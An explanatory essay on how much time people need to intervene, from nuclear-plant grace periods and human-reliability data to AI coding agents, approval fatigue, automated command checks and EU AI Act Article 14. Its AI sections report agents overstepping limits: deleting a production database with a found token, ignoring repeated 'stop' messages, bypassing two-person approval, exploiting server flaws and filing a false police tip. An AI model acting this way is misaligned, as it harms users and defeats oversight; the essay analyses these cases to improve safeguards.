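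The 30-minute period is a cautious design assumption, not an estimate of how long operators take to respond. ONR applies it to the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. When analysts estimate a plant's overall risk or plan for more severe accidents, they use realistic response times. The owner of a simpler facility, where faults are easier to diagnose, can argue for a shorter period.

In the United States, the American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard on this subject is ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, set minimum times that designers had to allow before they could count on an operator to act. If the plant needed the action sooner, designers had to automate it or redesign the system. A General Electric paper, *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, describes these criteria as simple timing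 requirements for preliminary design, with conservative margins. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in October 2024), also covers how a plant should calculate, validate and keep track of its time limits.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a compulsory time limit but never adopted one. NRC's *Item B-17* traces the question from 1978, when some plants relied on operators to switch emergency cooling to a new water source before a tank ran dry. The staff assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early part of an accident, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. They estimated that more automation would cost $72 million, but warned that their comparison of costs and benefits could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. In 2000 the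 NRC closed the question without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and procedures, along with a risk study of every plant, had dealt with the problem.

### Three Mile Island

Many of those improvements followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. After the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve opened to lower the reactor's pressure and then stuck open. Emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes later. Within another three minutes, the operators cut back the flow because they thought, from an instrument reading, that the cooling system was too full. They also thought the relief valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this showed only that the valve's control signal was off. More than 100 alarms were sounding. Nobody shut the backup valve for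 over two hours, and about half the core melted.

The operators had plenty of time but did not understand the situation. The emergency cooling came on automatically, as its designers intended, and the operators overrode it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been fairly minor if they had left the cooling on.

The accident therefore supports Britain's limit on cancelling safety systems more than it supports the 30-minute rule. The limit is also risky, because an automatic system can start when it should not, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. It is easier to justify for emergency cooling, because running the cooling unnecessarily for a while usually does far less harm than stopping it when the core needs water.

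Regulators also had plants rewrite their emergency procedures. With the new procedures, crews could respond to what the instruments showed, such as a falling water level, without first working out which accident was happening. This removed much of the time they had needed for diagnosis.

### Timing a manual action

Plants still rely on people for some actions, including several that protect the reactor during a fire. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its backups. The NRC then required plants to keep such cables apart, for example with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours. In the early 1990s it emerged that a widely used barrier material would not last as long as required. Some plants made up for this, without the NRC's approval, by planning to send workers to operate equipment by hand.

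The NRC proposed a rule that would have allowed this under set conditions. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, opposed the change, which it saw as the result of long-standing violations of the fire rules. It pointed out that most of the more than 400 public comments on an earlier draft had also been against it. The NRC eventually dropped the rule because it would not have reduced exemption requests much, and kept judging them one at a time. NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Unit Nos. 2 and 3* (2011), for example, granted an exemption to a plant in Pennsylvania.

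The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) tells the agency's staff how to judge these requests. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, even if they manage it only once in three attempts. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions.

To show that an action is reliable, the plant's engineers first calculate the time available. A randomly chosen crew then carries out the action while being timed. The crew wears breathing apparatus if a real fire would require it, and fetches tools from where the plant normally keeps them. But the plant cannot safely fill a corridor with smoke, and the crew may not be able to turn a valve while the reactor is running. The engineers therefore have to show that enough time remains for delays the demonstration could not include, such as a jammed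 handwheel, a locked door or a slower crew.

In 2004 the NRC asked six experts how much extra time would be enough. In one of their examples, a fire could open a reactor's relief valves, the kind that stuck at Three Mile Island. A worker can prevent this by pulling the right fuses.

| Step | Minutes in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| The control room detects and locates the fire | 5 |
| A supervisor briefs the worker and hands over the procedure | 1 |
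| The worker walks to the electrical cabinet | 1 |
| The worker finds and pulls the fuses | 1 |
| The worker reports back | 1 |
| Total | 9 |

The action took 9 minutes in the demonstration and 20 minutes were available, leaving a margin of 11 minutes. Each expert privately estimated how many extra minutes the action would take in a real fire. Their first estimates ranged from 1 to 30. After they compared their reasons, the range narrowed to between 9 and 18, and most of them were close to doubling the demonstrated time. Doubling it gives 18 minutes, so the action passes with 2 minutes to spare.

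That is a narrow pass. Adding the original 9 minutes to the experts' revised estimates gives totals of 18, 19, 19, 19, 21 and 27 minutes. Two of the six totals exceed the limit, as does their average of 20.5 minutes.

Whether doubling the demonstrated time is enough depends on how much crews vary. If crew times are lognormal with a spread of 0.6, about one crew in eight would still need more than twice the median time. The spread would have to be 0.3 or less to bring that down to one in a hundred. Both figures assume that the crew in the demonstration was typical. If it was faster than most, more crews would be too slow.

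After working through three more examples, the panel recommended a factor of at least two. The NRC presents this factor as an illustration and does not require it. The organizers had looked for measurements to base the margin on but found none they could use. They also considered the times in the ANS standard, but thought they were too broad, were probably too cautious for most actions during fires, and lacked a clear enough technical basis.

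### A curve for human error

A timed demonstration gives a pass or a fail, but analysts who estimate a plant's overall risk need a probability. Many have taken it from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983. One of its curves gives the chance that a control room crew has still not correctly diagnosed an abnormal event at a given time after the alarms. The handbook also has a more pessimistic curve for a first, rough analysis.

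| Minutes since the alarms | Chance of no correct diagnosis | Pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (certain) | 1 (certain) |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, the main curve is close to 10^(−t/10), where t is the time in minutes, so the chance of failure falls by a factor of ten every ten minutes. On this curve, the four minutes between the European and British clocks in the example of the leaking pipe would reduce the chance that the crew had not diagnosed the leak from about 1 in 400 after 26 minutes to 1 in 1,000 after 30.

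The figures are much less certain than that calculation suggests. Swain and Guttmann allowed for a tenfold error in either direction at 10, 20 and 30 minutes. In a later review of such methods, the NRC found that only a few of the handbook's error rates had any basis in data, and that Swain and Guttmann had probably adapted even those to fit nuclear plants. The rest were their judgment, formed over decades of studying how people work with machines in industry and the military.

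The shape of the curve is also open to question, because it implies that operators will correct any misunderstanding if they have enough time. On the main curve, the chance of failure after an hour is 1 in 10,000, yet the crew at Three Mile Island misread their plant for more than two hours. A single accident cannot disprove a small probability, but those operators had a mistaken explanation that fitted the instruments they trusted, and having more time did not lead them to correct it.

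Later methods have used more data but still have the same problem. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, based a curve on crews' response times in simulators. The NRC observed that analysts who use the curve in effect assume that a crew will always reach the right diagnosis given enough time. The institute added a second method that examines causes of failure, such as poor procedures or confusing displays, partly to check cases where the curve gave very low error rates.

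Expert judgment still fills many of the gaps. A newer NRC method, IDHEAS, models the uncertainty in how long crews take, but a panel of experts estimated its error probabilities. In South Korea, *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, 2024) used simulator records to study how long crews take to diagnose unexpected events. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) got their times for manual actions during fires by interviewing operators, but the NRC warns that operators can be optimistic about how quickly they work.

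### Whether automation slows the takeover

A plant that needs no operator action for 30 minutes gives its operators time, but they may also understand the situation less well when they have to step in. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this effect in 1995 with a simulated car-navigation task. People chose routes with a program whose role ranged, depending on the group, from offering advice to making the whole decision. When the program failed, people who had left everything to it took longer to decide than those who had worked without it. They had noticed the basic facts about as well but had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant. The effect was smaller for people who had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching the program solve it.

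In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found evidence for the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps until it fails, then harms performance. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analyzing information to recommending or choosing actions. This suggests that a display that calculates how fast a tank is emptying is safer than one that also recommends which valve to close.

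Jamieson and Skraaning may have failed to find the lumberjack effect among professional plant operators because their test was too weak, as Wickens and colleagues argued. Few licensed operators are free to take part in research, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Years of training and detailed procedures may also protect professionals from a loss that shows up in novices doing an unfamiliar task. The plant's slow pace may also hide the effect. A 30-second delay caused by automation could be disastrous in a car but make no visible difference in a plant where conditions change over many minutes.

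Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving professional crews a fault that needs a response within a minute or two. In a study large enough to detect the effect, it should appear if slow plants have been hiding it, but not if training protects the crews. A grace period is a sensible precaution under any of the three explanations because 30 minutes leaves room for a delay of seconds or even several minutes, though it helps less when a crew has misunderstood the plant.

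### Reactors that can wait for days

Some newer reactors extend the grace period from minutes to days. Westinghouse designed its AP1000, which now operates in China and the US state of Georgia, to stay safe for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or outside electricity. Valves open automatically, water flows down from tanks above the reactor, and natural circulation carries the heat away. After three days, someone has to refill a tank on the roof. The American company NuScale designed a smaller reactor that sits in a large pool of water and should cool itself indefinitely.

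Three days is long enough to bring in specialists, pumps and a fresh crew, so the response times of the people on duty hardly matter. Other failures still matter, such as a stuck valve or a tank that maintenance workers left only partly full. Gravity and natural circulation push water much less strongly than a pump does, so designers need thorough tests to show that the water will flow as they expect. Operators can also make an accident worse if the design lets them interrupt the cooling, as they did at Three Mile Island.

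These designs also change how many people a plant needs. NuScale planned to run as many as 12 reactors from one control room. In 2024 the NRC proposed a simpler type of license for operators at plants whose safety does not depend on them. Smaller crews and simpler licenses make sense only if the analysis behind the grace period is right, because a smaller crew with less training would be less able to cope if the analysis was wrong.

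Regulators have started to consider AI in the same terms. The NRC's 2023 plan for AI describes a scale from programs that inform a human's decision, through machines that decide under human supervision, to machines that decide alone. In 2024 the British, Canadian and American regulators published joint principles that call for closer scrutiny of an AI system the more autonomy it has and the more harm its failure could do.

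An AI adviser could save a crew several minutes of diagnosis, but Onnasch and colleagues' results suggest that depending on automation becomes risky when it recommends what to do. Plants could measure the effect with the kind of timed demonstration they already use for fires. They would run it once with the adviser working and once with it giving confident but wrong advice, then use the slower result as the time the crew needs.

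## AI agents that act on computers

An AI agent on a computer can run commands, edit files and send messages through accounts its user has opened to it, whereas an AI adviser in a control room would leave the operator to turn the valves. The agent can also work for a long time without pausing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

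### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. A production database holds the live records that customers depend on. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It deleted the database and the attached backups in about nine seconds.

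Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's computer. A token works like a password that lets a program use a service without a person logging in. PocketOS kept this one for managing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, such as staging, but did not make it clear which kind customers should choose. The agent used the token to send one command, which deleted the storage volume that held the database. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and Abdelwahab thinks the agent treated it as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem.

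A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but commands sent directly by programs took effect at once. That had suited scripts that engineers wrote in advance for a known purpose. An agent writes its commands as it works, so they may run before anyone has read them.

PocketOS's staff had almost no time to prevent the deletion. They were unlikely to see any sign of trouble until it was too late, and even an engineer watching every line on the screen would have had only seconds to act.

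The command also made the backups disappear from Railway's website, so the data seemed lost. But Railway keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered all the data. An automatically generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions significant data loss, probably because it draws on news reports from before the recovery. It also gives the length of the outage as 30 hours.

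Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, however the command arrives, and delays the deletion of backups too. This *grace period* lets people undo a deletion up to two days after the command, when previously they had to intervene before it. PocketOS's staff could have reversed their nine-second deletion without reacting any faster, since they would surely have noticed a missing database within two days.

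### The agent that ignored "stop"

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, had watched an agent delete her email and could not stop it from her phone. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she explains that she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which an agent condenses the earlier conversation to fit the limited amount of text a language model can process at once. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait.

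Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing. By 6:03 she had told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals. The agent kept running commands to delete everything old in the inbox. Yue ran to the computer and ended the program, but the agent had already irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

Yue noticed and understood the problem within minutes but had no working way to stop the agent. Her post explains why the instruction was lost, but not why her stop messages failed. The program may not have passed new messages to the model until it had finished its current job. In any case, a typed "stop" is just more text for the agent to process. To stop an agent reliably, the user has to be able to end the program itself or cut off its access to the account, from wherever they are.

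Yue's original instruction had a similar weakness, because it existed only as text in the conversation. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a founder's production database despite repeated typed instructions not to change anything. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions rather than treating it as a fixed limit. If Yue's email account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, compaction could not have removed that restriction.

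### What 695 incidents have in common

Both cases are among the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected from two public databases of AI failures. They sorted the incidents by what went wrong between the people and the system, and by how independently the system was working. They classified PocketOS as "no timely intervention", meaning people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. Of the 60 incidents in this category, 54 involved high autonomy, in which the system makes decisions and acts on them by itself. Yue's case is one of 42 classified as "intervention or handoff failure", in which someone recognized the problem but could not regain control. Only 17 of these involved high autonomy.

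Lack of time therefore played a part in 22% of the 242 high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the other 453. Failed stops and handoffs played a part in 7% of the high-autonomy incidents and 6% of the others. This would make sense if autonomy mainly reduces the time people have to intervene, while stop commands can fail in any system. For example, users of Replika, a companion chatbot with very little autonomy, reported that its sexual advances continued after they had rejected them. But the incident databases contain only publicly reported failures, and the loss of a company's data in nine seconds is more newsworthy than a slow mistake. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts.

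The individual cases are better evidence of how people lose control. An Australian telecommunications company's program kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not recall those already on their way. At a financial firm, someone tricked an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records by presenting the request as routine administration. The export needed no approval, and the firm's log recorded it only after the data had left.

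### Approval fatigue

One protection is to make the agent ask permission before each command, as Claude Code did by default on most plans until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and describes the *approval fatigue* that such requests cause, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them.

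To find out whether people were really checking approval requests, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. Anthropic's automated check, in which a separate language model reviews each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The table combines the two results; two of its figures were calculated from Anthropic's by subtraction.

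| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, so human approval was a poor backup in this test.

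The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's block rate stayed level. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so some would pass 50 well before the end of the working day.

The setting was artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have wanted to finish quickly. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made automated approval the default, where it also told business customers that teams using this mode complete about 25% more code changes.

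For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work. The decline during a session is easier to believe, because it fits the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited in 1983. A more realistic setting would probably narrow the gap of 75 percentage points but not reverse it, because the gap is so large.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. But users had chosen their own approval settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Also, a model graded the harm.

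### Approving less and interrupting more

People intervene in agents' work, though often not when the agent asks for approval. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

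Both can be true because refusing a command and interrupting the agent are two ways to object to the same action. Suppose two developers each disagree with ten of their agent's actions in a day. One reviews every command before it runs, so he refuses ten and never needs to interrupt. The other has turned approval off, so she has to interrupt ten times. She could be supervising just as closely as he is, or even more closely, since she doesn't have to review hundreds of safe commands.

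Anthropic interprets the figures as a sign of active monitoring, but the technology news site The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The data fit both views, because even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

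Interrupting works when a problem takes minutes to develop, such as when an agent takes the wrong approach to a bug. It would not have saved PocketOS's database. An experienced user may therefore catch more slow mistakes but be more exposed to a single fast one.

### Missing a defect with time to spare

Having enough time does not ensure that people find an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a defect that they missed in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied.

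Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They did more than the required minimum of checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of what they did could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of a customer's bill but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they did not recognize what it meant.

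Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the code, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more defects. Skill seemed to matter, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Most participants did not know what to test.

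A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, users of a reliable agent will see few of the failures that would keep them checking its work.

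### The tip that went unnoticed for weeks

Sometimes nobody is watching an AI agent as it acts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In some cases a model exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

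In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it recalled someone matching the description near the scene, although the website gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

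Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it misled no one. If a detective had received it, Anthropic's warning would probably have come much too late. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

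### Reviewing plans and changes

Users seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect preference rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people read the plans. Users can also take as long as they need to review a plan, because the work hasn't started yet.

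Plan review has a weakness, because an agent can depart from its plan. PocketOS's agent deleted the database in the middle of another job, so a plan approved at the start would probably not have mentioned the deletion. Reviewing the actual changes before they take effect avoids this problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all its changes together. Railway's website already works this way for changes to a project, which take effect only when the user deploys them. The method suits code and settings, which can wait, but not an agent that has to answer a customer immediately.

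Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether reviewers still catch them. Anthropic's experiment did this once per person. An employer could do it routinely and give reviewers a break when they start to miss the errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, because the results could also be used against employees in performance reviews.

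### Permissions and action limits

Narrow permissions would have protected PocketOS even if nobody had noticed what the agent was doing, because a token limited to the staging environment cannot delete a production database. But the limits have to apply to the agent itself as well as to the person it works for. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access in December 2025, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

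*Action limits set in advance* can list either forbidden actions or permitted ones. The instructions in the Philadelphia test listed forbidden actions, so they failed when the agent did something their writers had not foreseen. A list that permitted only reading pages and following links would have ruled out using the tip form, even if nobody had thought of it. The software would also have to enforce the list, since an agent can ignore or lose typed instructions.

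A list of permitted actions also blocks harmless actions that nobody thought to include, and someone has to keep it up to date. Many users respond by loosening the limits. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed its permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Limits that rarely interrupt ordinary work, like the cap on Citigroup's New York desk, are more likely to last.

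### Undo periods

People can undo most of what agents do. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about eight in every 1,000 actions would be irreversible. If each check takes a minute, a person could review those eight in eight minutes, compared with almost 17 hours for all 1,000. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of about a million actions. Nearly half of them were in software engineering, where changes are often easy to reverse, so the irreversible share may be higher in other kinds of work.

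An undo period has to cover every way of performing an action. Railway's undo period did not do this until after the PocketOS incident. While clearing one project's temporary files, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Someone also has to notice the mistake before the undo period ends. Two days is plenty of time to notice a missing database but would not have helped with the false police tip. Undoing an action also cannot retrieve leaked customer records or restore someone's place in a queue after others have moved up. In such cases, the protection has to work before the agent acts.

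### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. Claude Code asks for clarification over twice as often in highly complex tasks as in the simplest ones, and it does so more often than users interrupt it. When it stops, 35% of the time it offers a choice between approaches, and 11% of the time it seeks approval or confirmation. The agent waits for an answer, so the user can take as long as they like.

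Asking the user for clarification works only if the agent recognizes that it is unsure. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not stop to ask what the token was for. Training agents to ask more questions is worthwhile, but users still need limits that apply when an agent is confident and wrong.

### Automated checks and their critics

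Claude Code's automated check can review an agent's commands before they run, faster than any human reviewer. A quick filter flags doubtful commands, and a slower review examines only those. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about four in every 1,000, and an agent can usually find another way to proceed after such a block. At Anthropic, the check has stopped commands that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

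In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a code change does not authorize an agent to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, which shows that people working on their own projects catch some dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

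Automated searches for past incidents can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of Claude's work, which found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The search missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth case in that set, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those at a minute each. People can't do this work by hand, but they need to check that the search covers everything it should.

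Automated checks move human judgment to an earlier stage, when someone decides what the check should block, which accounts it should trust and when it should give up. This can be an improvement, because the people who write the rules have weeks to think, while a developer facing a request has seconds. However, a mistake in the rules affects every user at once, and most users will never have read them.

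A more serious problem is that the check and the agent may make the same mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that engineers can multiply the two failure rates to get the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent. If the cases that are hard for the agent are also hard for the check, more errors get past the check than the product predicts, and the difference is the covariance of the two failure rates across cases.

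Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent issues a dangerous command 1% of the time and the check misses 11% of those. If the failures are independent, 11 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous and get through. Now suppose half the work is easy and half is hard. In the easy half, the agent issues a dangerous command 0.2% of the time and the check misses 2% of those. In the hard half, the rates are 1.8% and 20%. The averages are still 1% and 11%, but about 18 of every 10,000 commands are now dangerous and get through.

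Claude Code's check runs on a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots. Hiding the agent's explanations from the check prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't remove any blind spots they share. Ghanem cites evidence that language models tend to make similar errors, but says nobody has yet measured how much this affects a whole process in which models write, defend and test software. He argues that other kinds of tools, such as fixed rules and mathematical proofs, can restore independence for the faults they cover. Railway's 48-hour delay is an example, since it works the same way regardless of any model's output.

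Ghanem leaves three jobs to people: deciding what the system is supposed to do, being accountable for the result, and halting it as a last resort. Halting is the hardest to do well because, as with a kill switch in share trading, someone has to notice in time that it is needed. Claude Code prompts the user after its check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may have been doing something else for an hour, and has to work out what the agent was attempting and why the check blocked it. The user has time to do this because the agent waits.

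## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to make intervention possible

Railway and Anthropic decided for themselves how to protect users from an agent's mistakes, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 will make human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. According to National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI safety components in products such as medical devices can also count. The Act does not apply to military systems. A general coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would usually fall outside the high-risk category, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for.

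### The five abilities in Article 14

In its current wording, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider must also enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

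| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Part of the response it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Noticing and understanding |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Noticing |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Understanding |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Deciding and acting |
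| 4(e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state | Acting |

Clause (b) is unusual for a law because it names a psychological bias. But it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, which is easier than resisting it. The power in clause (d) to reverse an output depends on whether anyone can still undo its effect. For example, a recruiter can restore an application that the software wrongly rejected, but only until someone else gets the job.

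Clause (e) requires the system to halt in a *safe state*. Simply stopping may not be safe, as automated cars and trading programs show, so a provider has to work out in advance what the system should do when someone interrupts it.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if the same look-alikes fool both people, just as an automated check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the AI agent it checks. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second human check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate, though a false match can do great harm in these settings.

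### Who has to do what, and when

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the organization that uses the system, called the *deployer*. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. For example, a provider might build a stop button, while a hospital using the system has to choose someone to watch it and give that person authority to press the button.

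Splitting the duties this way could leave neither party clearly responsible for giving the reviewer enough time. Suppose a provider designs a review screen for someone who checks 30 cases an hour, and the deployer assigns her 120. If the instructions set a limit of 30, the deployer has to respect it, but neither article expressly requires the provider to set one. The deployer's duty to give "support" could include giving her enough time, but the word is vague. BMJ Future Health (2026) warns that clinicians already working at the limits of their time and attention now have to oversee AI as well.

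None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed that date to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, it postponed the duties to August 2, 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

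A system already in use when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

### A stop button without enough time

A system could offer all five abilities and still leave the overseer helpless. In a hypothetical example, an AI system keeps gas pressure within safe limits in part of a city. Its operator has a clear manual, training on automation bias, a readable display and full authority to override the system. The stop button returns the main valve to a fixed, safe setting.

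A faulty sensor makes the system raise the pressure. An alarm sounds 40 seconds before the pressure becomes dangerous. The operator needs 15 seconds to notice the alarm, 30 seconds to understand it and 5 seconds to press the button. The valve then takes 10 seconds to move. The total time needed is 60 seconds, so the margin is minus 20 seconds.

A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system, as Article 14 requires. The provider could reply that it supplied everything on the list. They would have no figure to settle this because Article 14, unlike the UN rule for automated lane keeping, sets no minimum time to respond. It also does not specify what share of faults an overseer should catch or require a general test that intervention works.

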